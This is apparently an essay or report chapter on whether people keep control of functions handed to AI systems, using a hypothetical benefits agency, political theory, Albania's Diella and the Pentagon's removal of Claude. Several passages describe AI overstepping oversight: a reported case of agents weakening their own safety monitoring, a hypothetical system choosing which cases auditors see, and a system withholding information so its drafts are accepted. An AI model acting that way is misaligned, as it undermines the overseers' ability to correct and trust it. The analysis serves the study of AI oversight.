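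Bosses still have a reason to promise not to interfere, because subordinates who expect to be overruled stop looking for good ideas. But the promise is hard to keep, because it only matters when a proposal is bad for the boss, and that is when the boss gains by breaking it. Suppose that overruling a proposal would gain the boss an amount *G* today but damage the relationship, which would cost the boss *V* a year from then on. At an interest rate of *r*, the boss does better to keep the promise only if *G* is no more than *V*/*r*, so a single bad enough proposal will lead the boss to break it.

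One could argue that the minister still controls the agency because the AI system has only delegated authority, which the minister can revoke at any time.

But an AI system need not work less hard after a minister rejects its draft, so *V* is close to zero unless the rejection upsets a supplier or Parliament. The minister should then reject every bad draft. If the minister still signs every draft, the reason can't be to keep the system motivated. Either all the drafts are good or the minister can't tell which ones are bad, and the record of signatures would be the same in both cases.

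### If the minister can no longer find out

Real authority in the model differs from actual control. The formula (1−*E*)*e* measures how often the system's choice prevails, whereas actual control is an ability that people can have without using. A minister who rarely looks into the rules, but could understand them within a month, has little real authority and may still have actual control, just as someone who is happy at 20 degrees can leave a thermostat alone and still control it. A figure of 0.90 for the system's real authority therefore does not show whether the minister has lost control.

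In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal can always choose to become better informed. The effort required rises steeply as *E* approaches certainty, but they assume that the first small step takes almost none. The principal therefore always learns a little, and learns more when more is at stake. If congruence fell to 0.3 in year 8, the value of each unit of *E* would rise from about 0.15 to about 0.72, and the minister would start asking questions. As long as the first step takes almost no effort, the principal's loss of real authority tends to correct itself when it becomes harmful.

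The first step may be expensive at the agency. To get an independent view of the rules, the minister would have to find people who understand benefits and have them study cases that the AI system has been deciding for two years. Suppose that even this step costs the equivalent of 0.2 for each unit of *E*. It would be worth taking if congruence were 0.3 but not if it were 0.9, so the minister does best to learn nothing while things appear to be going well.

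This would be harmless if the minister noticed when congruence fell. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal knows the degree of congruence, α, from the start, but a real minister has to estimate it. The agency's accuracy figures don't help because they compare payments with rules that the system drafted. A minister who believes congruence is still 0.9 when it has fallen to 0.3 could still investigate, but would have no reason to think it worthwhile.

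If finding out becomes impossible, *E* is zero whatever the minister does. The system's real authority then equals *e*, which is 0.95, and the minister's legal right has no value because keeping it and giving it away would produce the same rules. The minister has then lost actual control over what the rules contain, not just the habit of using it. The minister could still refuse to sign, but an uninformed refusal would produce no rule rather than a better one.

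Aghion and Tirole show in a footnote that, if some projects would do real harm, even an uninformed principal can refuse to approve anything until the agent has shown that its proposal is not one of them. This only works with what they call hard information, which the principal can verify immediately and at no cost. A minister could, for instance, demand proof, not just a well-written assurance from the system, that a new draft cuts nobody's payments by more than a tenth. If the 60 auditors could check the proof, the minister would have some influence over the rules without understanding them in full.

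Aghion and Tirole's account of motives fits AI systems less well than the rest of their model. Their agent makes less effort when the principal interferes more, so the principal has a reason to hold back. An AI system's ability to find good options depends mostly on how its developers trained it, so a ministry has less reason not to check them.

A similar question is whether the agent will help the principal learn. In the model, an agent gains from a better-informed principal only if the principal's preferred option gives it more than a fraction *e* of the benefit it would get from its own preferred option. An agent that would get 90% of that benefit would help when *e* was 0.5 but not when it was 0.95. An AI system that is indifferent to whose option is chosen has no such reason to withhold information. But a system trained to get its drafts accepted might become less likely to help the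 principal learn as it became more capable.

Aghion and Tirole also consider a principal who lets the agent act first and can reverse the decision later at a cost, much as a legislature can impeach a president. The principal steps in only when the benefit is greater than the cost. At the agency, the main cost would be paying claimants some other way. If that cost were more than the minister could ever gain by stepping in, the delegation would be revocable in law but would work as if it were irrevocable.

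### Albania's AI minister

Conversely, an AI system could hold the legal right to decide while people keep the actual power. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent with formal authority still follows the principal's suggestion when the agent has learned nothing. The principal's choice therefore prevails with probability (1−*e*)*E*, where *e* and *E* are the probabilities that the agent and the principal, respectively, become informed. If Parliament gave the right to decide to a system that knew nothing, the people advising the system would make every decision they knew enough to make.

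Albania might seem to be an example. In January 2025 its government introduced Diella, a virtual assistant on the e-Albania public services portal. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a minister and promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible". The government's website lists Diella as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence.

Diella, Albania's AI minister, received the title without the legal authority. According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), the decree that approved the 16-member cabinet did not list Diella, and it made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Albania's constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person. When journalists asked President Bajram Begaj whether the arrangement violated the constitution, he stopped short of calling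 the role a ministerial post, according to CP24's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025). Diella roughly fits what Bagehot called the "dignified" part of government, though it has less legal power than Queen Victoria had.

There is also no good evidence that Diella has actual control of anything. An IT expert quoted in Shehu's *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026) said that nothing public showed the system had become an autonomous decision-maker. A commentator in Kosovo Online's *Avatar modeled after an actress becomes part of the Albanian cabinet* said that officials have the final say because they sign off on procurement decisions.

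The state agency AKSHI oversees Diella. In December 2025 a court ordered house arrest and other measures against senior AKSHI officials, whom prosecutors suspect of corruption. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the investigation concerns alleged tender-rigging. The allegations do not show that anyone manipulated Diella, but the people who build and run such a system may have more power over its results than its ministerial title suggests.

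The arrangement may be changing. Diella presented a new model of centralised procurement in a video message on 17 November 2026, according to JavaNews.al's *Më pak burokraci* (2026). 24 ore's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026) reported the same day that a second assistant, Gjoni, will join Diella in the new system. Rama said that everything will go through Diella, according to Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike* (2026).

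Diella's legal status would be the same whether it only passes documents between officials or comes to rank the bids. In the first case, people keep both legal and actual control of procurement. In the second, if officials sign the result because they know too little to disagree, Albania will have moved closer to the benefits agency's situation.

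## Deciding whether control given away by consent can be lost

Parliament approved every step of the handover at the benefits agency, and the minister signed every draft. Someone could accept that legal and actual control of the agency no longer coincide and still deny that anyone has lost control. On this view, people who rightfully hand over a function have transferred control of it, much as someone who sells a house has not lost the house. The decision to transfer it was also an exercise of control, since Parliament wanted accurate payments and chose a system that delivers them. If this objection is right, the record of the votes is enough to decide the case, and the other facts about the agency hardly matter.

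### Owning a decision and controlling it

The classical version of the objection comes from Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes calls someone who acts on another person's behalf an actor, and the person who gave the commission an author. An agreement the actor makes within the commission binds the author as fully as if the author had made it.

Hobbes founds the state on authorisation. To escape the dangers of life without government, people each give one ruler or assembly their right to govern themselves, and authorise whatever it does. Every subject is then an author of the sovereign's acts, so subjects who accuse the sovereign of wronging them are accusing themselves. They also can't take the right back without the sovereign's permission.

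In the agency's case, Parliament would be the author. If the AI system drafts a harsh rule and the minister signs it, Parliament can't complain that somebody did this to it. That seems right, and it matters for deciding whom to blame.

But people can own a decision without being able to change it. A parent who gives a teenager a credit card owes whatever the teenager spends, even if it is far more than the parent expected. Hobbes's subjects are the extreme case, because they own everything the sovereign does and can change none of it. If the argument works, it shows that a sovereign whom people have authorised does them no wrong. It doesn't show that they still control anything, and on Hobbes's account they don't.

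### Consent today and control tomorrow

The claim that a transfer is itself an exercise of control needs a different answer, because it is true at the moment of the transfer. The person can even keep some control for a while afterwards. A patient who agrees to have an appendix removed has some control over the operation while unconscious, because the surgeon is carrying out the patient's decision. That control ends if the surgeon finds something unexpected, because the patient never decided what to do about it and can't decide until the anaesthetic wears off.

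Rousseau makes a similar point about peoples and rulers in *That Sovereignty Is Inalienable*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762). He argues that a people can say it wants what its ruler wants now, but that it would be absurd for it to promise to want whatever the ruler wants tomorrow. Power can therefore pass to someone else, "but not the will". Rousseau accepts that a ruler's orders can count as the people's will if the people are free to oppose them and stay silent.

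In year 6, Parliament could approve of the drafts the AI system was then producing, but it could not yet have a view on how the rules should treat an illness that doctors first described in year 8. On Rousseau's test, Parliament's silence about the later rules counts as consent only if it could have opposed them, and the earlier vote doesn't show that it could.

Rousseau concluded that a people can never give up its sovereignty. He argued that a promise of unlimited obedience is void, because a master who may take everything gives nothing in return. Nor can parents make such a promise for their children, so each generation would have to be able to accept or reject the government. But he allowed a people to delegate work. In Book 3 of *The Social Contract*, government is a commission that covers particular acts but not making laws, and the people can limit, change or take it back. By this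 standard, the agency could hand over deciding claims but not making rules, so its handovers would first break the standard around year 6.

People who can't give up sovereignty may still no longer be in charge. Rousseau's conclusion is about the right to rule, which the people keep if a grant is void, even if the grant has already put somebody else in power. He writes that a government that uses the state's force for its own purposes creates two sovereigns, "one rightful and the other actual".

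The argument people cite most often on this question comes from Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which holds that the law should not enforce a person's agreement to become a slave. Mill reasoned that society respects people's choices about their own lives for the sake of their freedom. Because this choice would end all later ones, he argued, the principle of freedom can't require anyone to uphold it.

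Mill's argument is about what courts should enforce. It does not show that nobody can give up their freedom, although readers sometimes take it that way. Someone who agrees to become a slave can walk away if the courts refuse to enforce the agreement, but if they enforce it, that person is a slave despite having consented. Mill must have believed that the second outcome was possible, or he would have had no reason to argue against enforcement. His argument also gives no reason to strike down the agency's arrangements, since a Parliament that hands over benefits can still decide everything else.

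### Whether a parliament can give up its power

Parliament could reply that it is not like a slave or a subject, because it is sovereign and can always change its mind. The constitutional lawyer Dicey partly agreed in *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution* (eighth edition, 1915). He argued that a sovereign parliament can't limit its own power, because it can repeal whatever it enacts. The Act of Union with Ireland declared that the united Church of England and Ireland would remain established "for ever", but Parliament disestablished the Irish Church in 1869.

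Dicey rejected the further claim that a parliament can't surrender its power altogether, calling it a "strange dogma". People can't give up their free will while they live, but they can kill themselves. Similarly, a parliament can dissolve itself and leave no legal means of summoning another, or it can transfer its sovereignty to someone else. The English Parliament came close to a transfer in 1539, when it empowered the Crown to legislate by proclamation. At the Union of England and Scotland, both countries' parliaments transferred all their power to the new Parliament of Great Britain, which shows that even legal control can be lost completely by consent.

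The agency's Parliament has not done this. If it were the British Parliament, it could repeal every law behind the arrangement, and no court could stop it. The Institute for Government's *Review of the UK Constitution* (2023) still describes the traditional doctrine of parliamentary sovereignty this way.

Dicey also separated what a parliament may legally do from what it can do in fact. A sovereign faces an external limit, because people may disobey, and an internal one, because its members would never want to pass certain laws. The agency may have run into a third limit, because even a willing ministry could not obey an order to write its own eligibility rules if nobody there knew how. Whether Parliament could recall a lawful grant in practice is therefore a separate question from whether it legally may.

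### Three meanings of "lost"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "lost", which can make three different claims.

| Claim | What has to be true | Does valid consent defeat it? | The agency's rules in year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful taking | Someone acquired control without the right to it | Yes | No, if Parliament's votes covered what happened |
| Absence of control | People can no longer make the function go the way they choose | No | Possibly, for the minister |
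| Loss of control over who has control | People can no longer move the function to someone else | No | Depends on whether revocation would work |

The seller of the house is right to deny having lost it, if "lost" means wrongfully taken. But a doctor who notes that a kidney donor has only one kidney is describing the donor's condition, not alleging a wrong, and the description is true even though the donor consented. Similarly, "the minister has lost control of the rules" can mean that the minister no longer controls them, even if the minister agreed to hand that control over.

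Losing the ability to choose who has control is usually more serious than losing control itself. A traveller who leaves a friend in charge of a shop for a month gives up control of the shop, but can phone to put someone else in charge. If only the friend can open the safe or deal with the suppliers, appointing someone else may achieve little. The traveller agreed to the arrangement in both cases. At the agency, a minister who can't judge a draft might still be able to give the drafting to a university or a rival system. If so, the minister has lost control over what the rules contain but can still choose who writes them.

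The objection is therefore correct about wrongful taking and irrelevant to the other two claims.

### When delegation becomes abdication

Political scientists of the U.S. Congress have long argued about a similar distinction. Congress votes to delegate authority, so its consent is never in doubt, but they dispute whether it keeps control afterwards. One explanation for why it might not is what Postell (2023) calls the abdication hypothesis, which holds that members care more about re-election than about keeping control of policy, so they are fairly indifferent to what agencies decide.

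Kiewiet and McCubbins argue in *The Logic of Delegation* that what matters is how well a legislature delegates, not how much. They reject the conclusion of many scholars that delegation always ends in abdication, usually gradually. The agency's table of who does what is therefore only weak evidence of whether it has kept control, because it could tightly control a system that decides every claim and have no control over one that drafts a single rule.

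McCubbins argues in *Abdication or Delegation?* that delegation becomes abdication when the principal and the agent have conflicting interests and the principal has no effective check on what the agent does. The check does not require expertise. Legislators can wait for complaints from the people affected, which McCubbins calls fire-alarm oversight, instead of looking for problems themselves. They can also set the burden of proof. American law required drug companies to prove that a new drug was safe and effective before they sold it, whereas the Environmental Protection Agency had to prove that an industrial chemical was hazardous. The agency had not managed to regulate any of some 50,000 chemicals, except those that posed an imminent risk.

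The agency has at least one fire alarm, because claimants can complain to their members of Parliament about a bad rule. That counts against abdication, although it only helps if someone can get the rule changed. There is no sign yet of conflicting interests, since the drafts may suit the ministry well. This is therefore still delegation by McCubbins's conditions.

The two conditions should not carry equal weight, though, in deciding whether people have lost control. The lack of a check is evidence that control has gone, even while the AI system's goals happen to match the minister's. Conflicting interests determine how much the loss harms people.

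### What an authorisation covers

Consent rules out a claim of wrongful taking only for what people agreed to hand over. Even Hobbes, who wanted a sovereign's authority to be nearly unlimited once people had granted it, held that ordinary agents bind those who authorised them only within their commission, "but no further". Before anyone relies on Parliament's approval, they need to know what Parliament approved and on whose behalf.

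The English jurist John Austin, whom Dicey quotes, thought that members of the House of Commons were trustees for the voters, and that it was absurd to suppose voters had empowered them to give the Commons' power away. Dicey replied that no English court recognised such a trust, though he accepted that the voters were the real sovereign in a political sense. Both views can apply to the agency. Parliament's votes made the handovers lawful, so the voters can't say that anyone broke the law. But few of them may ever have been asked whether the ministry should stop being able to write its own rules, so the votes don't show that the people agreed to this.

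#### Approving the steps without the sum

Parliament voted on each change at the agency, but it may never have approved the combined result. Suppose that in year 6 members agreed to let the AI system draft the rules because the minister would still choose among alternatives. In year 8 they allowed a single draft because it saved time and the minister would still sign it. The second vote removed the safeguard that had justified the first, and nobody reconsidered the first decision.

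One could reasonably reply that the members who voted in year 8 could see what earlier votes had done, so by approving the last step they approved the whole arrangement. This is convincing if they were shown the whole arrangement, but much less so if the papers described only the change. Law & Liberty's *Why Congress Cedes Power to the Administrative State* gives a reason to expect that the papers described only the change. Protecting a legislature's powers benefits all its members, but no single member gains much by doing the work, so they do too little of it and the shortfall accumulates.

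A sunset clause, one of the devices McCubbins discusses, would help, because it makes an agency's authority expire unless the legislature renews it. A renewal vote decides whether the whole arrangement continues, so it is better evidence of approval than any number of votes on changes to it.

#### Approving in ignorance

Consent doesn't require full knowledge. Patients can consent to surgery without knowing everything about it, and McCubbins argues that legislators need to know only enough to judge whether an agency is serving their interests. Members of Parliament could therefore have consented without understanding how the AI system worked.

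They did need a warning about the main consequence. Mill held that someone about to take a risk should usually be warned and then left to decide. A label on a poison, for example, does not restrict the buyer, who can't want to be ignorant of what the bottle contains. If the ministry told Parliament in year 6 that within two years it would probably be unable to write the rules itself, and Parliament voted for the change anyway, the vote covered that outcome. The vote did not cover it if officials knew and kept quiet. If nobody could have known, Parliament accepted a risk that turned out badly, and it can't complain that anyone wrongfully took control from it.

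#### Approving under pressure

Competition, which Bengio's 2025 report links to passive loss of control, can leave people little room to refuse a handover. An army might give target selection to an AI system only because its enemy had done so and human officers were now too slow. Rousseau wrote that yielding to force is "an act of necessity, not of will", and that handing a purse to a robber with a pistol gives the robber no right to it.

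Competition differs from robbery because usually nobody is making a threat to obtain the consent. And if pressure always cancelled consent, Hobbes's sovereign would have no valid authority, because people set it up to stay alive, and most government purchases would be invalid, because governments buy most things out of need. So the army's authorisation is probably valid.

Pressure weakens the argument that the transfer was an exercise of control. If the army would have been destroyed had it refused, its commanders had little control over whether to hand the function over, even though they signed the authorisation. The benefits agency is under less pressure because it has no rival to beat. A tight budget may have made the cheaper option attractive, but Parliament could have paid for caseworkers.

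#### Stretching an instruction

An AI system may also do more than the people who instructed it meant to allow. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI found agents treating routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. Something similar would happen at the agency if a system with permission to draft the rules began choosing which cases the auditors saw, to avoid delays. Parliament approved the drafting, but nobody would have approved the choice of cases, so that handover would not have been authorised.

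Later silence might repair a defect in the authorisation. If Parliament knew what the system was doing, could have stopped it and let it continue for two years, we can fairly say that Parliament accepted it. Silence from people who didn't know, or who knew and could do nothing, is not acceptance. A company that supplies the system should not rely on a minister's signature to cover everything the system does. Hobbes warned that anyone who deals with an agent without knowing the limits of the agent's authority does so at their own risk.

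### A rule for the agency

An assessor should use the authorisation to decide whether anyone took control wrongfully, but not to decide whether people still have control. The assessor considers one function and one person or body at a time, and first checks whether the approval covered what actually happened, including its main foreseeable consequence. Then, without considering the record of votes, the assessor checks whether that person or body can still make the function go the way they choose, and whether they can still give it to someone else.

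The caseworkers lost control of individual claims, even though Parliament had the right to reassign the work, and they may never have agreed to it. The minister's handover of the eligibility rules seems to have been validly approved, since Parliament voted for the single draft. That conclusion would change if officials had hidden from Parliament that nobody in the ministry would be able to write another. Either way, whether the minister has lost control of the rules depends on what would happen if the minister tried to change them.

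## Testing whether a handover can be reversed

Suppose the minister, who has every right to take the function back, signs the one-line order that revokes every delegation. It takes effect within hours, but the next morning 60 auditors have to do the work that 4,000 caseworkers used to do. They can get through very little of it, so the order has only stopped the function.

The minister lacks practical reversibility, the ability to take a function back in the time available and without more hardship than people could bear. It differs from the power to refuse a single decision, because such a refusal leaves the rest of the arrangement running.

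### Six conditions

An assessor can check six conditions, in this order because the answers to the later ones depend on the earlier ones.

1. Legal power to revoke. Somebody must have the right to end the arrangement without needing the supplier's agreement.
2. People able to resume the work. They need the skill now, or there must be enough skilled people left to train the rest.
3. Working alternatives. People need records they can read, software that runs without the AI system, and somewhere to work. A rival AI system can also fill a gap, but moving a function from one AI system to another doesn't return it to people.
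4. Time. The return has to finish before the interruption does serious harm.
5. A bearable cost, counting hardship and mistakes as well as money.
6. The ability to agree to act. Whoever must cooperate in the return has to be able to reach a decision and stick to it.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe how most of these could fail together. They expect people to depend on automated processes for their livelihoods and to lose the skills needed to take back command. Halting the AI systems would then become increasingly expensive, as shutting off a power grid would be today. They call this "irreversible entanglement" and think it would result from small, apparently sensible decisions that each save time or money. They argue from incentives and offer no measurements. Their argument also combines lost skill, which makes a return slow, with dependence, which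 makes it expensive. An assessor should keep the two apart because their remedies differ.

The ability to agree to reverse a handover is the easiest condition to overlook. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, counts it as an accidental loss of control if people become so dependent on AI that they can't collectively decide to shut it off. Competition makes this more likely. An army that gave up AI alone would be outmatched, so each army might be willing to give it up only if its rivals did too.

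For accidental losses, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically and allow a quick reset, much as stock exchanges halt trading. These suit AI systems that are interacting too fast for people to follow, because the trouble ends once the connection is broken. They would do little for the agency, where stopping the AI system is the easy part. Gruetzemacher's proposal to prepare society for a shutdown in advance fits the agency better. Preparation makes a shutdown less damaging, and officials who know that the damage would be manageable are more likely to authorise one.

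### A power that existed only in law

In a well-known British case, the government met the first condition and little else. Section 4 of the Statute of Westminster 1931 provided that no future British Act would apply to a dominion, such as Canada, unless the Act declared that the dominion had requested and consented to it. On Dicey's view of sovereignty, Parliament could repeal section 4 like any other law and resume legislating for Canada.

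The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for the dominions, discussed this in *British Coal Corporation v The King* (1935), where it held that Canada could abolish appeals to it in criminal matters. Lord Sankey accepted that Parliament could, in abstract law, repeal section 4, but added that this "is theory and has no relation to realities".

Lord Sankey made the remark as an aside and offered no test for telling theory from reality. The six conditions provide a plausible one. Canada's judges, police and officials would have followed their own parliament, so Britain would have had nobody to carry out a law that Canada rejected, and the consequences of imposing the law by force would have been far worse than Britain could bear.

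Newfoundland, by contrast, was able to take power back because the people who held it helped. Close to bankruptcy, it had asked Britain to suspend its self-government, and a commission appointed in London ran it from 1934 until 1949.

The minister's order would also fail for lack of people to carry it out, although nobody would resist it as Canada would have resisted Britain's.

### Who decides what is bearable

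The minister who would sign the revocation order would not go hungry as a result. The AI system has the best figures, but if ministers rely on its forecast of the cost, its output influences whether they remove it. The supplier would profit from a high estimate. The people who would bear the cost, here claimants and taxpayers, should make the judgement. In practice, a body that answers to them, such as Parliament, would make it using estimates from someone independent of the system and its supplier.

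Parliament also needs to know the reason for the return, because families who would never accept a month of late payments to save on licence fees might accept it to get rid of a rule that cut off every tenth household. If the ministry could bear the burden of a return but prefers not to while things are going well, it has kept its control. An assessor should therefore ask what burden people would accept if the system were doing serious harm. It is better to settle this in advance, because a minister in the middle of a crisis can call almost any burden unbearable.

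### How long the agency would need

The minister's legal power is intact, so the next thing to check is staffing. Suppose each experienced caseworker can train five recruits a year, and the recruits then train others at the same rate. The workforce then grows sixfold each year. If *n* experienced caseworkers remain, the agency has *n* × 6<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years and is back to 4,000 when *t* = ln(4,000/*n*)/ln 6.

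| Experienced staff left | When | Years to regain 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | Year 4 | 1.06 |
| 60 | Years 6 and 8 | 2.3 |
| 1 | Never reached in this case | 4.6 |
| 0 | Never reached in this case | Impossible from within |

The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that nobody leaves, that enough people apply, and that trainers can spend their time training. If each person could train only two recruits a year, 60 would need 3.8 years.

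Each halving of the staff adds less than five months to the recovery time, whether the agency goes from 4,000 to 2,000 or from 120 to 60. A manager tracking recovery time would therefore see nothing alarming in any single cut until the last experienced people leave, when the time goes from a few years to never. The ministry could still look for retired caseworkers or borrow staff from another country, but it would be starting again with whoever it found.

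Claimants can wait only weeks. To get back to 4,000 staff within eight weeks by training alone, the agency would have to keep about 3,000 experienced staff, which would remove most of the reason for buying the AI system. By this measure, it had already cut too far in year 4, when it still had 600 experienced staff.

Other arrangements would have to cover the gap. The ministry could pay existing claimants last month's amount, which needs only simple software, and keep its few experienced people for new claims and urgent changes. Parliament could also replace the rules with a flat payment for a year or two. Either would pay some people too much and others too little. Parliament would have to judge whether that is bearable, but the ministry would be in a much stronger position if it had already prepared and tested such a scheme.

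Writing the eligibility rules is a separate function, and it may be easier to take back. The existing rules stay in force while people write new ones, so the ministry would have months rather than weeks. It would need a few dozen good drafters instead of thousands of caseworkers, and it could hire some of them from universities or other ministries. But drafters need to know how rules work out in real cases, and since year 6 most of that experience has been in the AI system's records, so the function that employed the most people is not necessarily the hardest to recover. Taking the function back in a year or two seems possible if the records are readable.

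### Relying on the AI system during the return

If the AI system keeps deciding claims while the recruits train, nobody waits for money, so the deadline of a few weeks no longer applies and taking 2.3 years may be quite bearable. With the same staff and law, the agency in year 8 may well pass the test if the system can stay on, but it fails if the minister has to switch the system off at once.

The relevant answer depends on why the minister wants the function back. If Parliament has decided that people should hear these cases, or the ministry wants to depend less on one supplier, the system can carry on until people are ready to take over. That would not work if someone has hacked the system, the supplier has gone bankrupt, or the minister suspects that the system is treating claimants wrongly and hiding it, because the ministry would have to rely for more than two years on the same system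 or supplier that made the return necessary.

An assessor should report separate results for an orderly return and an abrupt one. The abrupt return matters more to a claim about control, because people most need to take a function back when they can't trust whoever has it.

As a middle course, the minister could freeze the rules, so that the system still applied them but drafted no new ones, and have the auditors recheck a random sample of its decisions. People would then have to take less on trust. This would help if the problem was in how the system drafted rules, but not if it was in how the system handled individual claims and there were too few auditors to catch it.

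### Whether people keep skills they stop using

The retraining figures also assume that the 60 auditors can still do a caseworker's job. The most discussed evidence on this kind of skill comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI tool can mark suspicious spots on the screen while they look.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used records from four Polish centres that had introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. From then on, according to The Hospitalist, the centres randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without AI. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the introduction, 1,443 in total by 19 doctors. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall of 1.6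 to 10.5 percentage points.

The main weakness is the before-and-after comparison, because anything else that changed at the centres over the same months could have contributed to the fall. Sánchez (2026) reviews AI's effects on doctors' reasoning in *Augmentation or erosion?* and classes the result as a signal that needs further testing. In Sánchez's view, studies like this don't establish how large such effects are or how long they last. Detection rates fell more steeply in centres where they had started higher, and the researchers took this to mean that even highly skilled doctors are affected. They may be right, but unusually high rates also tend to fall back by chance.

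A Norwegian trial did not find the same thing. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI tool, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers counted the procedures in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

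| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The tool helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, neither group did significantly better or worse once the tool was removed than before it was introduced. A small loss is still possible, because the interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of up to 24 per cent in the odds of finding a polyp. The Polish study estimated a 31 per cent fall, though in the odds of finding an adenoma. Three of the less experienced doctors also performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a separate study by Okumura and colleagues, also describes that study's findings as reassuring.

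So it is uncertain whether working with AI weakens this skill at all. But every doctor in these studies kept performing colonoscopies, whereas the agency's auditors had stopped deciding claims by year 6 and thousands of their colleagues had left. A closer comparison is the lawyer imagined in the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by an AI system without writing any. The article includes no measurement of what such a lawyer would lose.

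The ministry could test its own auditors cheaply by giving them a few hundred claims that caseworkers had decided and checked before year 6, with the decisions removed, and seeing how many they got right. If the auditors did badly, they would need retraining before they could train others, and the 2.3 years would start only after that.

### Removing Claude from the US defence department

In 2026 the US Department of Defense had to remove an AI system it had come to rely on. The system, Anthropic's Claude, was the first AI model approved for the department's classified networks. It also worked inside Maven, a Palantir platform that supplies intelligence analysis and helps select targets. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, but the department insisted on freedom to use the model for any lawful purpose.

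On 27 February President Trump ordered most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. PBS reported that the Pentagon got six months because the technology was already embedded in military platforms. Ma (2026) adds that Anthropic was one of the few AI companies allowed to work in classified settings. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which extended the ban to the department's contractors after the same six months.

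The department's right to stop using Claude was not the obstacle. A federal judge left that right intact when striking down the wider blacklisting on 27 August, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). An appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American, in *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, that swapping one model for another was simple. Changing everything built around the model was harder, because staff had to remove each integration separately and any replacement needed security approval. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worried that people who had learned to spot Claude's mistakes would keep looking for those mistakes when the new model made different ones.

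A Reuters story of 19 March, carried by Air Force Times, reported that staff were doing some of Claude's work by hand in Excel and that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven. Some staff were "slow-rolling" the change, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, hoping the two sides would settle. The head of one contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Fortune (2026) reported that the military meanwhile kept using Claude in the war with Iran.

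The department took about seven months to stop using Anthropic's tools. On 10 September its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that the Maven work had moved months before (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October a BBC story in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), reported that the department had stopped using the tools. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) reported that this was more than a month after the deadline and that nobody had explained the delay.

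This is good evidence that a large organisation can remove an embedded AI system against the wishes of many of its staff. The organisation met all six conditions for leaving one supplier. Its ability to act is supported by one official's remark that people complied because "no one wants to end their career over this". The warning about certification proved too pessimistic in Maven's case, which is a reason to prefer trials to experts' estimates when judging how hard a return would be.

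The story is poor evidence that people can take work back from AI, because the work went to other AI models, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. The spreadsheets are the only part of it in which people resumed what Claude had been doing, and an official called that shift wasteful. Claude's role was also narrower than that of the agency's system. Kahn compared it to a chatbot that summarised information and could not launch a weapon.

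The department also reversed the handover gradually, although the reasons it gave called for stopping at once. Michael had warned that a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it misled the military, yet the military kept using Claude for months during a war. No such poisoning seems to have happened, but the episode doesn't show how the department would have managed if Claude had become unavailable or untrustworthy on the first day.

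Michael concluded that relying on a single model had been a mistake and that the department needed several. At the agency, the same policy would let the minister switch rule drafting to a rival system within months, and so keep control over which system does the work, but it would not add any caseworkers.

### Irreversible acts of control

One could object that an irreversible handover shows nothing about whether the people who made it are in control, because people often get what they want by doing things that can't be undone. A family that demolishes an old house can't get it back, but nobody would say the family lost control by demolishing it.

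But a demolition leaves nothing more to decide about the house. A benefits agency makes new decisions every day, and consenting to a handover doesn't give anyone control of those later decisions.

Permanent rules are a harder case. Suppose a parliament could fix a minimum payment forever. The members who voted for it would get what they voted for every year because nobody could change it, so permanence would strengthen their control over the result. Their successors would have no control over it. The original members would, however, know what they were fixing, unlike a parliament that permanently handed over the power to write rules. The objection therefore works for commitments whose content is known, but only for the people who make them.

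Anthropic makes a related distinction in its published constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to think and behave. The company expects to give AI systems more autonomy as trust in them grows. It considers granting them high-stakes power that people can't revoke a much bigger step, which calls for extreme caution and which it wants to avoid for now where possible. It also recognises that people might accidentally let such power become irrevocable in practice. That describes the danger at the agency well, since Parliament never voted for anything permanent. But a company's statement of its hopes doesn't restrain the ministry, which could get into the same position with any supplier's system.

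### Not knowing when to reverse

A handover could also meet all six conditions and still continue long after people should have ended it, because nobody notices a problem. The World Economic Forum article argues that a law can guarantee that the person in charge is able to intervene, but not that they can tell when they need to. The agency already has this problem, since its accuracy figures would look just as good if the rules had become harsh.

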